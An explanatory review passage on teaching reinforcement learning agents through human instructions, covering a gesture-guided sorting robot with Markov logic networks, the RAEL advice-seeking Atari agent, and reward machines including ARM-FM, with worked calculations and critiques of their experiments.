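where nᵢ(x) counts the ways of filling in the variables of Fᵢ with objects that make the formula true in x. The constant Z ensures that the probabilities of all descriptions add up to 1.

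Suppose the robot is carrying ball 1, which is red. Basket 1 is red and basket 2 is blue. The network contains a single formula, with a weight of 2, in which x stands for a ball and y for a basket:

carrying(x) ∧ sameColour(x, y) → goTo(y)

If the robot goes to basket 1, the formula is true for every ball and basket. If it goes to basket 2, the formula is false for ball 1 and basket 1, because the left side holds and the right side does not. The count is therefore one lower, and

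P(basket 1) / P(basket 2) = exp(2n) / exp(2(n − 1)) = e² ≈ 7.4

If these are the only two options, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A weight of 0 would make them equal, and a weight of 5 would make the red basket 148 times as probable as the blue one. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a probability in the same way. Here the scores come from formulas that a person can read, rather than from a neural network as in a reward model.

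Weights are also useful when instructions conflict. Richardson and Domingos asked four members of a university department to describe it in logic, and the 96 formulas they collected contradicted one another. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the formulas would have been useless without repairs, but a Markov logic network can still calculate sensible probabilities from them. The soccer players that Kuhlmann and colleagues trained could not settle conflicts this way, because every piece of advice had the same fixed value.

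### The rule about matching colours

Pradyot gave the system the predicates of the sorting task, including colorequal(a, b), which means the same as sameColour(a, b). A program called Alchemy then learned the formulas and weights from pairs of states and instructions. It starts with formulas with a single predicate, tries longer ones, and adjusts the weights to make the examples more probable.

Alchemy treated anything the examples didn't mention as unknown rather than false. This matters because the teacher only showed the robot what to do. If someone points at one of two red baskets, that doesn't mean the other would have been wrong.

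For the action of going to a basket, one of the learned formulas was

−15.5892: ¬Carrying(a1) ∨ ¬colorequal(a1, a2) ∨ ¬Goto(a2)

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The formula is true unless the robot is carrying a1, a2 has the same colour, and the robot goes to a2. This looks like advice to avoid the matching basket, but the weight is negative. Richardson and Domingos explain that a formula with a negative weight is equivalent to the opposite formula with a positive weight:

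15.5892: Carrying(a1) ∧ colorequal(a1, a2) ∧ Goto(a2)

The network therefore assigns a higher probability to situations in which the robot takes a ball to a basket of the same colour. On its own, this formula makes the matching basket about 5.9 million (e^15.5892) times as probable as another basket.

A second formula, Goto(a1) with a weight of −8.25381, makes the robot less likely to go anywhere. For a matching basket, the two weights add up to 7.34, which gives odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of going there. For any other basket, only the negative weight applies, and the odds are about 3,800 to 1 against. Of the eight formulas that Pradyot lists, only these two mention Goto, though the complete network may contain more. Most of the others reflect facts about the task. For example, the robot can't be next to a ball that is already in a basket.

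A person can read this rule and see that the robot has understood the gestures correctly, but it takes some effort because the formula has three negations and a negative weight. Richardson and Domingos also warn that when formulas share variables, as they usually do, a single weight no longer corresponds to a particular probability. The teacher would have to add up the weights, as above, to find out how strongly the robot prefers the matching basket.

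The predicates also made the rule much easier to learn. Because colorequal was already in the robot's vocabulary, the gestures only had to show that this relation mattered. Without it, Alchemy would have had to learn that the ball and the correct basket always share a value of the colour predicate, which would probably have taken more examples. If the robot had had no colour predicate at all, it could not have learned the rule from pointing.

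### Two instruction models and a Q-learner

The complete system works as follows:

1. For six episodes, a human instructs every action. The robot stores each gesture with the current state, once as an action instruction and once as a feature instruction.
2. The robot always carries out the action instruction. To compare the two readings fairly, it would have to try both from exactly the same starting point, which is hard to arrange in the real world.
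3. During these episodes the robot also updates its Q-values. Going to an object takes a variable number of time steps, τ, so the update discounts the value of the next state by γ^τ instead of γ.
4. After six episodes, the robot learns one model from each set of stored instructions. The action model predicts which action the teacher would choose. The feature model predicts which object the teacher would point out, and a separate Q-learner chooses an action based on the reduced state.
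5. From then on there are no more instructions. In each state, the action model, the feature model and the ordinary Q-learner each propose an action, and the robot follows the most confident one. It then updates its Q-values with the reward it receives.

Confidence is the difference between the probabilities of a model's two best actions:

confidence(s) = π(s, best action) − π(s, second-best action)

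Suppose the action model gives the red basket a probability of 0.70 and its second-best action 0.20. The feature model's two best actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, and the Q-learner's have 0.50 and 0.30. The confidences are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.20, so the robot goes to the red basket.

Najar and Chetouani classify this as model-based policy shaping, meaning that the agent keeps a model of its teacher alongside what it learns about the task. The formulas stay fixed after the six episodes, whereas in Maclin and Shavlik's network further learning changed the advice and made it unreadable. The Q-learner takes over where it is more confident. Chetouani (2019) and co-authors used the same confidence measure in TICS, a framework for robots that learn what a teacher's signals mean while they learn the task.

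### Replacing a colour every 200 episodes

Pradyot's first experiment tested whether the robot could cope with new colours. In each block of 200 episodes, every episode began from the same state, and after the block a new colour replaced an old one. The robot with instruction models continued to do well after each change, unlike an ordinary tabular Q-learner.

The robot improved over the course of the experiment, although it received no further instructions. Six episodes had not been enough to build complete models, and the models' confidence was low in some states. In those states, the Q-learner gradually took control as it gained experience.

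This is good evidence that the system generalises, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gestures, because the ordinary Q-learner had neither the gestures nor the predicates. A fairer comparison would have included relational Q-learning, in which an agent learns from rewards alone but describes states with predicates such as colorequal.

### One reading or both

The second experiment compared three learners, each with a Q-learner. One treated every gesture as an action instruction, another treated every gesture as a feature instruction, and the third used both readings. All three received the same instructions and then faced random arrangements of colours.

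The learner with only feature instructions did worst and got stuck at about 40 steps per episode. Pradyot suggests that it had reached a local maximum, where small changes to its behaviour brought no improvement, and notes that other systems that focus on one object at a time have had the same problem. The projection may also have contributed. When the robot attends to ball 3, it keeps that ball's colour but loses the colours of all the baskets, so it can't work out where the ball belongs until the feature model directs its attention to the right basket.

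The learner with both readings did about as well as the one with only action instructions. After 1,000 episodes it needed 13 steps to sort the balls, two more than the minimum. Each ball takes four actions: reaching it, picking it up, going to a basket and dropping it. The minimum is presumably 11 rather than 12 because the robot can start next to a ball. If the two extra steps are ordinary moves, they reduce the total reward only from 142 to 140.

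Pradyot suspects the extra steps come from the feature model, which the robot still followed in nearly 20% of states, a share that rose slightly as learning went on. The action model apparently made up for most of the bad choices, which was possible because the task has few states and actions. Pradyot blames the confidence measure and calls it naive.

The measure can underrate a good action model in the sorting task. If the robot is carrying a red ball and two baskets are red, the model may give each basket a probability of 0.48. The difference is zero, so the model counts as having no confidence, although both actions are correct. The feature model can then take over with a worse suggestion. Pradyot acknowledges that the measure fails when several actions are good, and mentions letting the models vote as a possible alternative, but doesn't expect voting to help in this task.

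The measure also ignores rewards, so a model that is confidently wrong keeps its influence until another model becomes more confident, however badly its suggestions turn out. Pradyot proposes including the rewards earned by following each model. In some early trials with better measures, the robot seemed able to overcome incorrect instruction models, but Pradyot gives no figures.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the system can mostly avoid the worse reading of an ambiguous gesture without being told which reading that is. The system did no better than a robot that always assumed the teacher was naming an action. To show that keeping both readings is worthwhile, Pradyot would need a task in which feature instructions are sometimes the better choice. The game with eight adversaries might have been suitable, but Pradyot tested the combined system only on sorting.

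### Pointing at real objects

In these experiments, the simulator gave the robot the identity of the object the person meant, but the physical robot had to work it out using a camera. The physical robot had a wheeled base, an arm with five joints and a Microsoft Kinect, which is a camera that also measures depth. A second Kinect outside the arena tracked the positions of the teacher's joints. The software extended a line from the teacher's right shoulder through the right wrist until it reached an object.

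This method works best if the objects are far apart. At a distance of 3 metres, an error of 5 degrees moves the end of the line by about 26 centimetres, which may be enough to select the wrong basket. The robot also had trouble seeing small objects, so the researchers placed identical objects on coloured boxes and changed the task to matching the colour of the box. They positioned everything carefully to make it easy to grasp. Pradyot reports implementing the full system on this robot but gives no success rates, so the measured results all come from simulation.

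Robots still have difficulty interpreting pointing gestures. *GIVE* (2026) deals with vision-language-action models, neural networks that control a robot based on camera images and text. These models usually rely on detailed text to identify an object. The position of the person's hand isn't enough to show which object they mean, so *GIVE* also draws a line on the image, starting at the index finger. This is much like Pradyot's line from shoulder to wrist, except that a neural network now interprets the image.

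A better line only helps to determine which object the person is pointing at, not what they want done with it. Words can be more useful for this than a confidence measure. Pradyot's system treats action and feature instructions separately, so it can't handle a request such as "Search in the black cupboard", which specifies both an action and where to direct attention. *Instance-anchored interaction evidence* (2026) combines gestures with a verbal instruction. It scores each object by how likely it is that the person indicated it, and the instruction determines how the robot uses the scores. If the person points at one cup and asks the robot to move "the others", it should move the cups with low scores.

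## An Atari player that asks for advice when it is uncertain

Pradyot's robot needed a teacher for every action in its first six episodes, including actions it might soon have learned on its own. An agent that chooses its own questions could need far fewer instructions. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) built RAEL (Relational Active Advice Elicitation), an agent that asks an expert only three to five questions during training. Sriraam Natarajan worked on both RAEL and the 2012 robot.

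The group tested RAEL on a block-stacking task and two Atari games. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out.

### Q-values for objects and relations

RAEL uses relational reinforcement learning, an approach from the late 1990s that describes states, actions and Q-values with predicates. Q-values then depend on the relations between objects rather than on the specific objects, so what an agent learns with three blocks can also apply to seven.

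The learning method comes from Das, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains*. Fitted Q-learning turns the estimation of Q-values into a series of ordinary prediction problems. The agent plays some episodes and records each state s, action a, reward r and next state s′. For every record, it uses its current Q-values to calculate a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

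It then fits a new function that predicts y from s and a, plays more episodes with the new Q-values, and repeats the process.

Here the function consists of relational regression trees. A regression tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number, and in a relational tree the tests contain variables. In one example from Das and colleagues, trucks carry boxes between cities. The tree for unloading a box first tests whether truck B is in the destination city D, and gives the highest Q-value if it is. Because B and D are variables, this one branch covers every truck and city.

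A single tree gives a rough estimate, so the method uses gradient boosting, which adds further trees to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If the target is 10 and the first tree predicts 7, the second tree learns to predict the missing 3. If the second tree predicts 2, the third learns to predict the remaining 1. The Q-value is the sum of all the trees' predictions.

Das and colleagues trained agents to stack three to five blocks and tested them with six and seven. The agent with boosted trees finished within two steps of the shortest solution in 82% of the tests, compared with 76% for an agent with a single tree. In the delivery task, the figures were 80% and 61%. Both agents did badly when they had to put one particular block on another, which may require clearing both blocks first. The figures there were 24% with boosted trees and 32% with a single tree. Boosting also makes the policy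 harder to read, since a person has to add up several trees to see why an action has a certain value.

### Choosing a state to ask about

The games produce pixels, so RAEL needs a labelling function. Golivand and colleagues used OC-Atari, a tool that identifies the objects on the screen, and described each state with predicates such as leftOfLadder. This discards a lot of information. If the kangaroo can be at any of ten positions to the left of a ladder, face either way, and stand, crouch or jump, 60 different images become leftOfLadder. They warn that this can severely hinder learning, and they hoped that advice would help. But the conditions in the advice use the same predicates, so advice can't distinguish situations with the same description either.

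Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent plays training episodes and fits its trees to the results.
2. It plays evaluation episodes and calculates how uncertain it is in each state it visits.
3. It shows the expert the most uncertain state and stores the answer.
4. In later rounds, it can use the stored advice whenever the advice applies.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the policy:

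H(s) = − Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the sum is over all actions. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely.

Suppose the Q-values for going up, left and right are 3.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Das and colleagues mention that Q-values can be turned into probabilities by making each probability proportional to the exponential of the Q-value. The probabilities here are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.39. In another state, the Q-values are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, which give probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three actions, so RAEL would ask about this second state.

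High entropy doesn't always mean that the agent needs help. If there is a diver at the same distance on either side, going left and going right may be equally good. Asking would then use up one of the agent's three questions and teach it very little. Pradyot's confidence measure had the same weakness when two baskets were red. The agent also won't ask about a state in which it is confident but wrong.

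RAEL also times its questions crudely. Entropy determines which state the agent asks about, but not when it asks. The agent asks one question after every round until it has used up the budget, so all the questions come in the first three to five rounds, when the Q-values are least reliable.

Two more recent systems decide more carefully when to ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving agent distinguishes uncertainty about an unfamiliar state from uncertainty about whether its actions are safe. It asks an expert when either exceeds a threshold that adapts during training, and a cooldown period keeps it from relying on the expert constantly. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026), each question to a language model carries a penalty, and the agent predicts how valuable the answer would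 be. That prediction is closer to what the agent needs to know than its uncertainty is, because an agent choosing between two equally good options would have no reason to ask for advice.

### Advice with a condition

An answer consists of one or more preferred actions and, optionally, the condition under which they apply. In one example from Golivand and colleagues, the submarine is low on oxygen, faces left, and is below and to the right of two visible divers. The description of this state contains eight predicates. The expert recommends moving up to get more oxygen and marks only one predicate as relevant:

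oxygenLow → move up

The advice now applies whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. If the expert names only the action, RAEL uses all eight predicates as the condition. The advice then stops applying as soon as the submarine turns to face right, even though it still needs oxygen. By stating the condition, the expert tells RAEL which features of the situation made the action right, which Pradyot's robot had to infer from many gestures.

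The agent follows advice only some of the time. At each step it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with two rates, one for exploration and one for taking advice, for example 0.1 and 0.6. If the number is below 0.1, the agent takes a random action. If it is between 0.1 and 0.6 and some advice applies, the agent takes the advised action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. When advice applies, the agent follows it 50% of the time, explores 10% of the time and relies on its Q-values the remaining 40%. Both rates can fall during training.

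Advice also changes the Q-values. When the agent takes an advised action, it first calculates the usual update and then makes sure that the result is higher than the value of every other action by at least a small margin δ:

Q(s, advised) ← max( Q(s, advised), highest other Q-value in s + δ )

If moving up is worth 2, moving towards a diver is worth 5, and δ is 0.1, the agent records 5.1 for moving up. The next set of trees learns from this number.

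Golivand and colleagues describe advice as a soft constraint that the agent can abandon if the advice is bad, which is true of the random draw but less so of the Q-values. Each time the agent takes the advised action, it records a higher value for that action than for any alternative, however little reward it received. Unless the trees fit the records imprecisely, bad results can lower that value only until it exceeds the best alternative by the margin. The soccer players that Kuhlmann and colleagues trained could unlearn bad advice because the bonus stayed fixed while the learned values adjusted, whereas RAEL's bonus grows as much as needed to give the advised action the highest value.

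### Returns after 300,000 steps

Golivand and colleagues compared RAEL with three other agents. One was a neural network that learns from pixels with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Another was NUDGE, from *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), which uses a neural agent to help find the weighted logical rules that make up its policy.

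The third was BlendRL, which Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) designed to combine rules with a neural network. They wrote instructions in English, such as going up if the player is on a ladder, and GPT-4o turned them into rules. In Kangaroo, other rules shift control to the neural network when a monkey or coconut is close and back to the logical policy when nothing is nearby.

The table shows the average return after 300,000 steps of training.

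| Game | Neural PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL | RAEL, actions only | RAEL, actions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 40 | 110 |

RAEL learns something useful earlier than the others. Conditions more than doubled RAEL's return in Seaquest, but the difference of 4 in Kangaroo may be due to chance, because Golivand and colleagues give no error margins for RAEL.

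The comparison stops at 300,000 steps, which is very early for the neural agents. As Golivand and colleagues point out, these agents usually need millions of steps. Shindo and colleagues trained BlendRL for 20 million steps and updated it once every 65,536 steps (128 steps in each of 512 parallel copies of the game). If Golivand and colleagues kept these settings, BlendRL had been updated only four times when the comparison ended. After its full training, it scored 12,619 in Kangaroo and 4,204 in Seaquest, against human scores of 2,739 and 4,425. These scores come from games with enemies and different rewards, so they aren't directly comparable with RAEL's. The 300,000-step results don't show which agent would be better after full training.

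Golivand and colleagues also made the games easier than the originals by reducing the threats. For example, they removed the coconuts that monkeys throw in Kangaroo and the missiles in Seaquest. Rules are at a disadvantage when an agent has to aim or dodge. When Shindo and colleagues tested NUDGE in Seaquest with the enemies present, it scored only 64, while the PPO agent scored 837. RAEL might have the same difficulty because it has no neural policy to take over.

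RAEL also depends entirely on the list of objects. When Shindo and colleagues randomly hid between 10% and 50% of the objects from a trained BlendRL agent, its performance fell considerably, even though part of the agent still received the pixels. Golivand and colleagues report no such test for RAEL.

### Agreement with rules from GPT-5

An agent's returns don't show whether it learned what the expert meant. Golivand and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 write rules for playing well and measured the share that the trained agent satisfied, which they call policy fidelity. For this test, the game Kangaroo included a monkey.

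| Advice | Kangaroo with monkey | Simplified Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Actions only | 75% | 44% |
| Actions and conditions | 100% | 75% |

The advantage of stating conditions is plausible, because each answer then covers more states. But fidelity is a weak measure of how well the agent plays, because GPT-5's rules are predictions about what will work, and an agent could find a good strategy that breaks them. Advice with a condition also has the same form as a reference rule. Kangaroo had four reference rules, and the agent without advice satisfied one. The budget allowed three questions, so three answers that matched the other rules would have been enough for a perfect score. The score may therefore largely reflect whether the agent retained what the expert told it.

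In the block-stacking task, the agent earned more reward and learned more steadily with advice than without it. But Golivand and colleagues didn't test an agent that asked the same number of questions about randomly chosen states. Their results support giving advice, especially advice with conditions, but don't show how much the agent gains by using entropy to choose which states to ask about.

The quality of the answers matters as well. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), advice helped less as the adviser became more uncertain. When uncertainty was low, a human adviser with an advice quota of 10% did about as well as simulated advisers with quotas of 20% and 100%, so a small quota can be enough if the adviser is reliable. RAEL cannot estimate an adviser's reliability, which its designers leave to future work. With only three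 answers, one mistake would make a third of its advice wrong.

### Up and down the ladder

In another experiment, Golivand and colleagues gave the agent advice before training instead of waiting for it to ask. They used a version of Kangaroo without threats, which the agent could learn to play almost perfectly by itself. The advice was to go up whenever it was on a ladder, so they raised the Q-value of going up there and expected the agent to learn faster. Instead, the agent began to climb down the ladder so that it could climb up again, and it got stuck repeating this.

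An example with made-up numbers shows how raising Q-values can cause such a loop. Suppose that γ is 0.9, δ is 0.1, and the kangaroo can earn a reward of 1 in five steps from the floor above the ladder. Walking on from that floor is then worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Suppose also that the whole ladder is a single state, as it is under the predicate onLadder, and that going up leads to the upper floor in one step. Going up is then worth 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59. Going down a rung leaves the kangaroo on the ladder, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. The agent already prefers to go up, so the advice to go up is correct but unnecessary.

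With the margin, going up is nevertheless valued at 0.53 + 0.1 = 0.63. In the next round, going down a rung leads to a state that seems to be worth 0.63, so the value of going down rises to 0.57. The margin then raises the value of going up to 0.67, and later to 0.70, 0.73 and eventually 1.0. On the upper floor, stepping back onto the ladder is worth 0.9 times the ladder's value. Once the ladder's value reaches 0.73, stepping back is worth slightly more than walking on, which is worth 0.66. The agent then keeps stepping back onto the ladder and climbing up as advised, and never collects the reward.

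Wiewiora writes that with potential-based shaping, no cycle of states yields a net benefit. RAEL lacks this guarantee because it subtracts nothing when the kangaroo leaves the ladder. RAEL also raises the value again whenever the agent takes the advised action, so experience can't correct that value as it would correct a poor initial Q-value.

The advice itself was sound. BlendRL gives its Kangaroo agents almost the same rule, to go up if the player is on a ladder on the same floor, and they still collected rewards when Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies. BlendRL uses the rule only to choose actions. Separate neural networks estimate the values of states from experience, so the rule doesn't make the ladder look more valuable than it is.

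Golivand and colleagues conclude that it is often better to avoid advice in simple environments. This goes further than their evidence, which concerns one piece of advice and one way of using it. Their fidelity scores are also hard to reconcile with their account. The agent with advice alone satisfied all three reference rules for this version of the game, and the score fell to two out of three only when they combined the advice with reward shaping. The fidelity score may not detect the problem, because an agent stuck in the loop still goes up whenever it is on the ladder.

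Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, looked for a way to use any advice without changing which policy is best. In an earlier method, the agent learned a potential from the advice while it learned the task. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof that this method left the best policy unchanged, and their experiments confirmed that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. Their correction fixed this problem, but good advice no longer made learning faster.

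They solve this by biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at the start and gradually reducing the bias to zero. In their experiments, agents learned faster with useful advice and still found the best policy when the advice was misleading. RAEL can already reduce the probability of following advice in this way. To get the same protection, it would also have to stop raising the Q-values.

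## Task descriptions turned into reward machines

The expert who advised RAEL could recommend an action for a type of situation, but the game's own reward still defined the task. People also describe whole tasks in stages, such as "get the key, open the door and reach the goal". *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reward machine, an automaton that can represent such an instruction and supply the reward for following it.

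### A machine for a key, a door and a goal

A simple reward machine consists of:

- a finite set U of states, or stages, with a starting stage u₀ and usually at least one final stage
- a set P of propositions, such as "the agent has a key"
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next stage when the machine is in stage u and σ is the set of propositions that are true
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step.

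After every action, the labelling function determines which propositions are true. The machine then moves to its next stage and outputs the reward. In the general form, each stage can instead output a reward function, such as one that also penalises a robot for using too much force.

Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had a language model write a reward machine for DoorKey, a small grid world in which a locked door separates the agent from its goal:

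| Stage | Condition | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | The agent has a key | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 (has key) | The door is open | 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 (has key) | The agent no longer has a key | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 (door open) | The agent is at the goal | 3 (finished) | 1.0 |

If no condition holds, the machine stays in its current stage and pays nothing. In one possible episode:

1. The agent wanders around and receives 0.
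2. It picks up the key. The machine moves to stage 1 and pays 0.2.
3. It drops the key by mistake. The machine returns to stage 0 and takes back the 0.2.
4. It picks up the key again and receives 0.2.
5. It opens the door. The machine moves to stage 2 and pays 0.3.
6. It reaches the goal and receives 1.0.

The total is 1.5, the same as without the mistake. A reward for the goal alone would give the agent no sign of progress until the last step.

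Machines can also contain branches and loops, so they can describe tasks such as fetching coffee and mail in either order or patrolling four rooms indefinitely. A machine has a finite number of stages, so it can reward every third visit to a room, but it can't base a reward on an exact count of visits that may grow without limit.

### Why the agent needs to know the stage

In DoorKey, a full description of the grid shows whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. In other tasks, the right reward depends on events that the current state doesn't record. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The agent observes only its location and receives a reward of 1 for entering the office if it has already visited the coffee machine.

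An ordinary Q-learner has a single table entry for entering the office from the corridor. If it has coffee on half of its visits, the target for this entry is sometimes 1 and sometimes close to 0, so the estimate stays in between. The agent can't learn to get coffee first, because its table treats arrivals with and without coffee as the same situation.

The solution is to add the machine's stage u to the state. The agent then learns a value for each combination of location, stage and action:

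Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

The table now has one entry for entering the office before getting coffee and another for entering it afterwards, and the value of the second approaches 1. The reward again depends only on the current (combined) state, the action and the next state, as Q-learning requires, so any standard algorithm can learn the task. However, the table is larger, since a grid with 100 locations and a machine with four stages make 400 combinations.

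### One experience for every stage

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use each experience to update the agent's Q-values for every stage of the machine. After each step from s to s′, the agent calculates what the reward and the next stage would have been from each stage, then updates its Q-values for all of them. For example, an agent that walks into the office without coffee receives no reward, but it can work out from the machine that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if it had already had the coffee.

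Suppose all values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the agent enters the office without coffee, the value of entering without coffee stays at 0, but the value of entering with coffee rises to 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1, even though the agent has never carried any. By the time the agent finds the coffee machine, it may already know the way to the office.

The calculated experiences are as reliable as the real one, because the machine's stage doesn't affect how the agent moves through the building. When the agent stores its values in a table, the method is therefore guaranteed to find the best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every combined state. The method only works with algorithms such as Q-learning that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. It also takes more computation, since the agent makes one update per stage.

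The 2018 paper applied the same idea to several tasks at once, so an agent that passed the office while on patrol could use that experience to improve at delivering coffee. That agent learned a separate set of Q-values for each stage of each machine, while the 2020 version learned a single function that takes the stage as an input.

Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method 60 times in an office world with four tasks. Agents that updated every stage learned all four tasks optimally, and much faster than Q-learners that received the same stages but updated only the current one. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each transition, was faster at first but settled on worse policies. Its skill for getting coffee always led the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even when another one would have made the whole trip shorter.

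The difference was larger in a simulation of a running robot with six joints. The robot received 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. With updates for every stage, it averaged nine laps per episode over 20 runs, compared with about six with the hierarchical method. The standard algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

In another task, the robot had to pass a series of markers and received a large reward only at the last one. Updating every stage helped much less, because the calculated experiences rarely contained a reward either. Some runs did well, but the results were unreliable. The hierarchical method performed best.

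### Machines from a planner

Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote their reward machines by hand. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues generated them with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A person states only the goal, such as having coffee and mail delivered to the office. The planner finds which steps are necessary and which can happen in any order, and a short procedure turns the plan into a reward machine.

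However, someone first has to describe the conditions and effects of every action, and mistakes in that description carry over into the plans. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning (Abridged)*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues report that an agent guided by flexible plans needed 70,000 training steps on the last of four office tasks to come within about 10 steps of the shortest solution. A hierarchical learner without plans needed at least 1.8 million to do as well. In a Minecraft-like world, the same kind of guidance didn't help. The planner's description didn't fully match that world, where an agent carrying wood past a tool bench automatically turns it into a plank, even if it needs the wood for something else.

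### How ARM-FM writes a machine

ARM-FM replaces the planner with a language model that already has some general knowledge of doors, keys and mining. The model receives a description of the task, an image of the environment and information about how the environment works. It then produces a reward machine in three parts:

- **The automaton.** The prompt asks for as few stages as possible and for rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. The conditions have to describe the state of the world, such as having a key, rather than an action such as pressing "pick up".
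- **The labelling functions.** For each condition, the model writes a short Python function that returns true or false. The function for having a key checks whether the object that the agent is carrying is of the type "key".
- **A description of each stage.** This is a short instruction in English, such as "pick up a blue key".

A second language model acts as a critic. It checks whether the machine covers cases such as losing the key, whether every stage is reachable, and whether the agent could exploit the rewards. It approves the draft or lists changes for the first model to make. The machine for DoorKey took three rounds. The labelling functions go through a similar review, and a person can take the critic's place in any round.

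During training, the agent receives the environment's reward plus the machine's. Its policy is a neural network with two inputs, the observation and an embedding of the current stage's description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" therefore have similar embeddings, so training on one can help the policy with the other. Arbitrary stage numbers would not encode this similarity.

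The agent stores each experience only with the stage the machine was in, instead of using it to update every stage, so ARM-FM's advantage in the experiments must come from the extra rewards and the descriptions.

### Corrections by people

Castanyer and colleagues list where a person stepped in. The machines for DoorKey, for a task with a blocked door, for mining a diamond and for all 1,000 tasks in a further test needed no correction. In three other cases, a person changed something:

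- In one of the tasks with locked doors, the model had forgotten that the agent might drop the key. A person pointed this out, and the model added a transition back to the earlier stage.
- In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to search side rooms for a key, the first machine gave too few rewards. A person advised the model to reward progress such as entering new rooms.
- In the robot tasks, the agent grasped the object but didn't move it to its destination. A person changed the sizes of some rewards and left the conditions as they were.

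The first two corrections were ordinary comments in English, but someone had to know that keys can be dropped, or see that the rewards were too sparse. The third required changing numbers, and it came after the problem appeared in the agent's behaviour.

### Rewards that an agent could collect in a loop

RAEL's agent in Kangaroo got stuck going up and down a ladder because advice had inflated the value of climbing. A reward machine could cause a similar problem if a loop through its stages had a positive total reward. Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy for the original task if no loop does and the final reward is larger than the total the agent can collect before it. In the DoorKey machine, picking up the key adds 0.2 and dropping it subtracts 0.2, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the two actions.

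The machine they print for the robot tasks contains a positive loop, although they state that all their machines avoid them. It gives a reward of 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 for a successful grasp. If the robot then lets go, the machine subtracts 0.4 and returns to the start. The robot is still near the object, so it can collect the 0.2 again. Each round of approaching, grasping and letting go therefore earns a net 0.2, before discounting. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0, which is more than the 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.9 the robot gets from the machine for completing the task directly. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would reduce the net reward of each round to zero.

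The agents still learned most of the robot tasks, so they evidently didn't settle into this loop there. Adding three numbers is enough to find the error, whereas a similar flaw in a neural reward model would be much harder to spot. Even so, either the critic and the person who adjusted the rewards both missed it, or one of them introduced it.

Even without positive loops, a reward machine can change which policy is best. In the KeyCorridor machine, an agent that already has the key can earn 0.5 by opening the red door, or 0.75 if it first stands on the purple door. If the purple door is out of the way, the extra 0.25 may make a detour worthwhile. Potential-based shaping would prevent this because its bonuses don't depend on the route.

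### Results with locked doors, diamonds and robot arms

Castanyer and colleagues tested ARM-FM in four environments, each time adding a reward machine to a standard learning algorithm. They averaged their results over three random seeds.

| Environment | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Find keys and open doors in a grid | DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), DQN with a curiosity bonus, a language model that chooses the actions itself | Higher reward in every version of DoorKey; nearly perfect on three harder tasks, where the others made no progress |
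| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | Gather wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond | PPO with a reward only for the diamond | Consistently completed the sequence; PPO alone made minimal progress |
| Meta-World | Move objects with a robot arm | SAC, an algorithm for continuous movements, with a reward only for success | Higher success rates in most tasks |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Up to ten tasks with different rules and goals | Rainbow, an improved DQN | Maintained a high success rate with ten tasks; Rainbow alone failed as tasks were added |

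In a separate MiniGrid test, the researchers used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to reward the agent when the screen resembled a description of the finished task. This agent made no progress either. They suspect CLIP has trouble with spatial relations and with MiniGrid's abstract graphics, which show the agent as a red triangle.

The learning curves for a task with two locked doors suggest why the reward machine helps. The agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards for keys and doors. Its success rate on the whole task rose sharply, but only once it could collect them reliably. Without these rewards, an agent would have to find two keys and open two doors by chance before it received any feedback.

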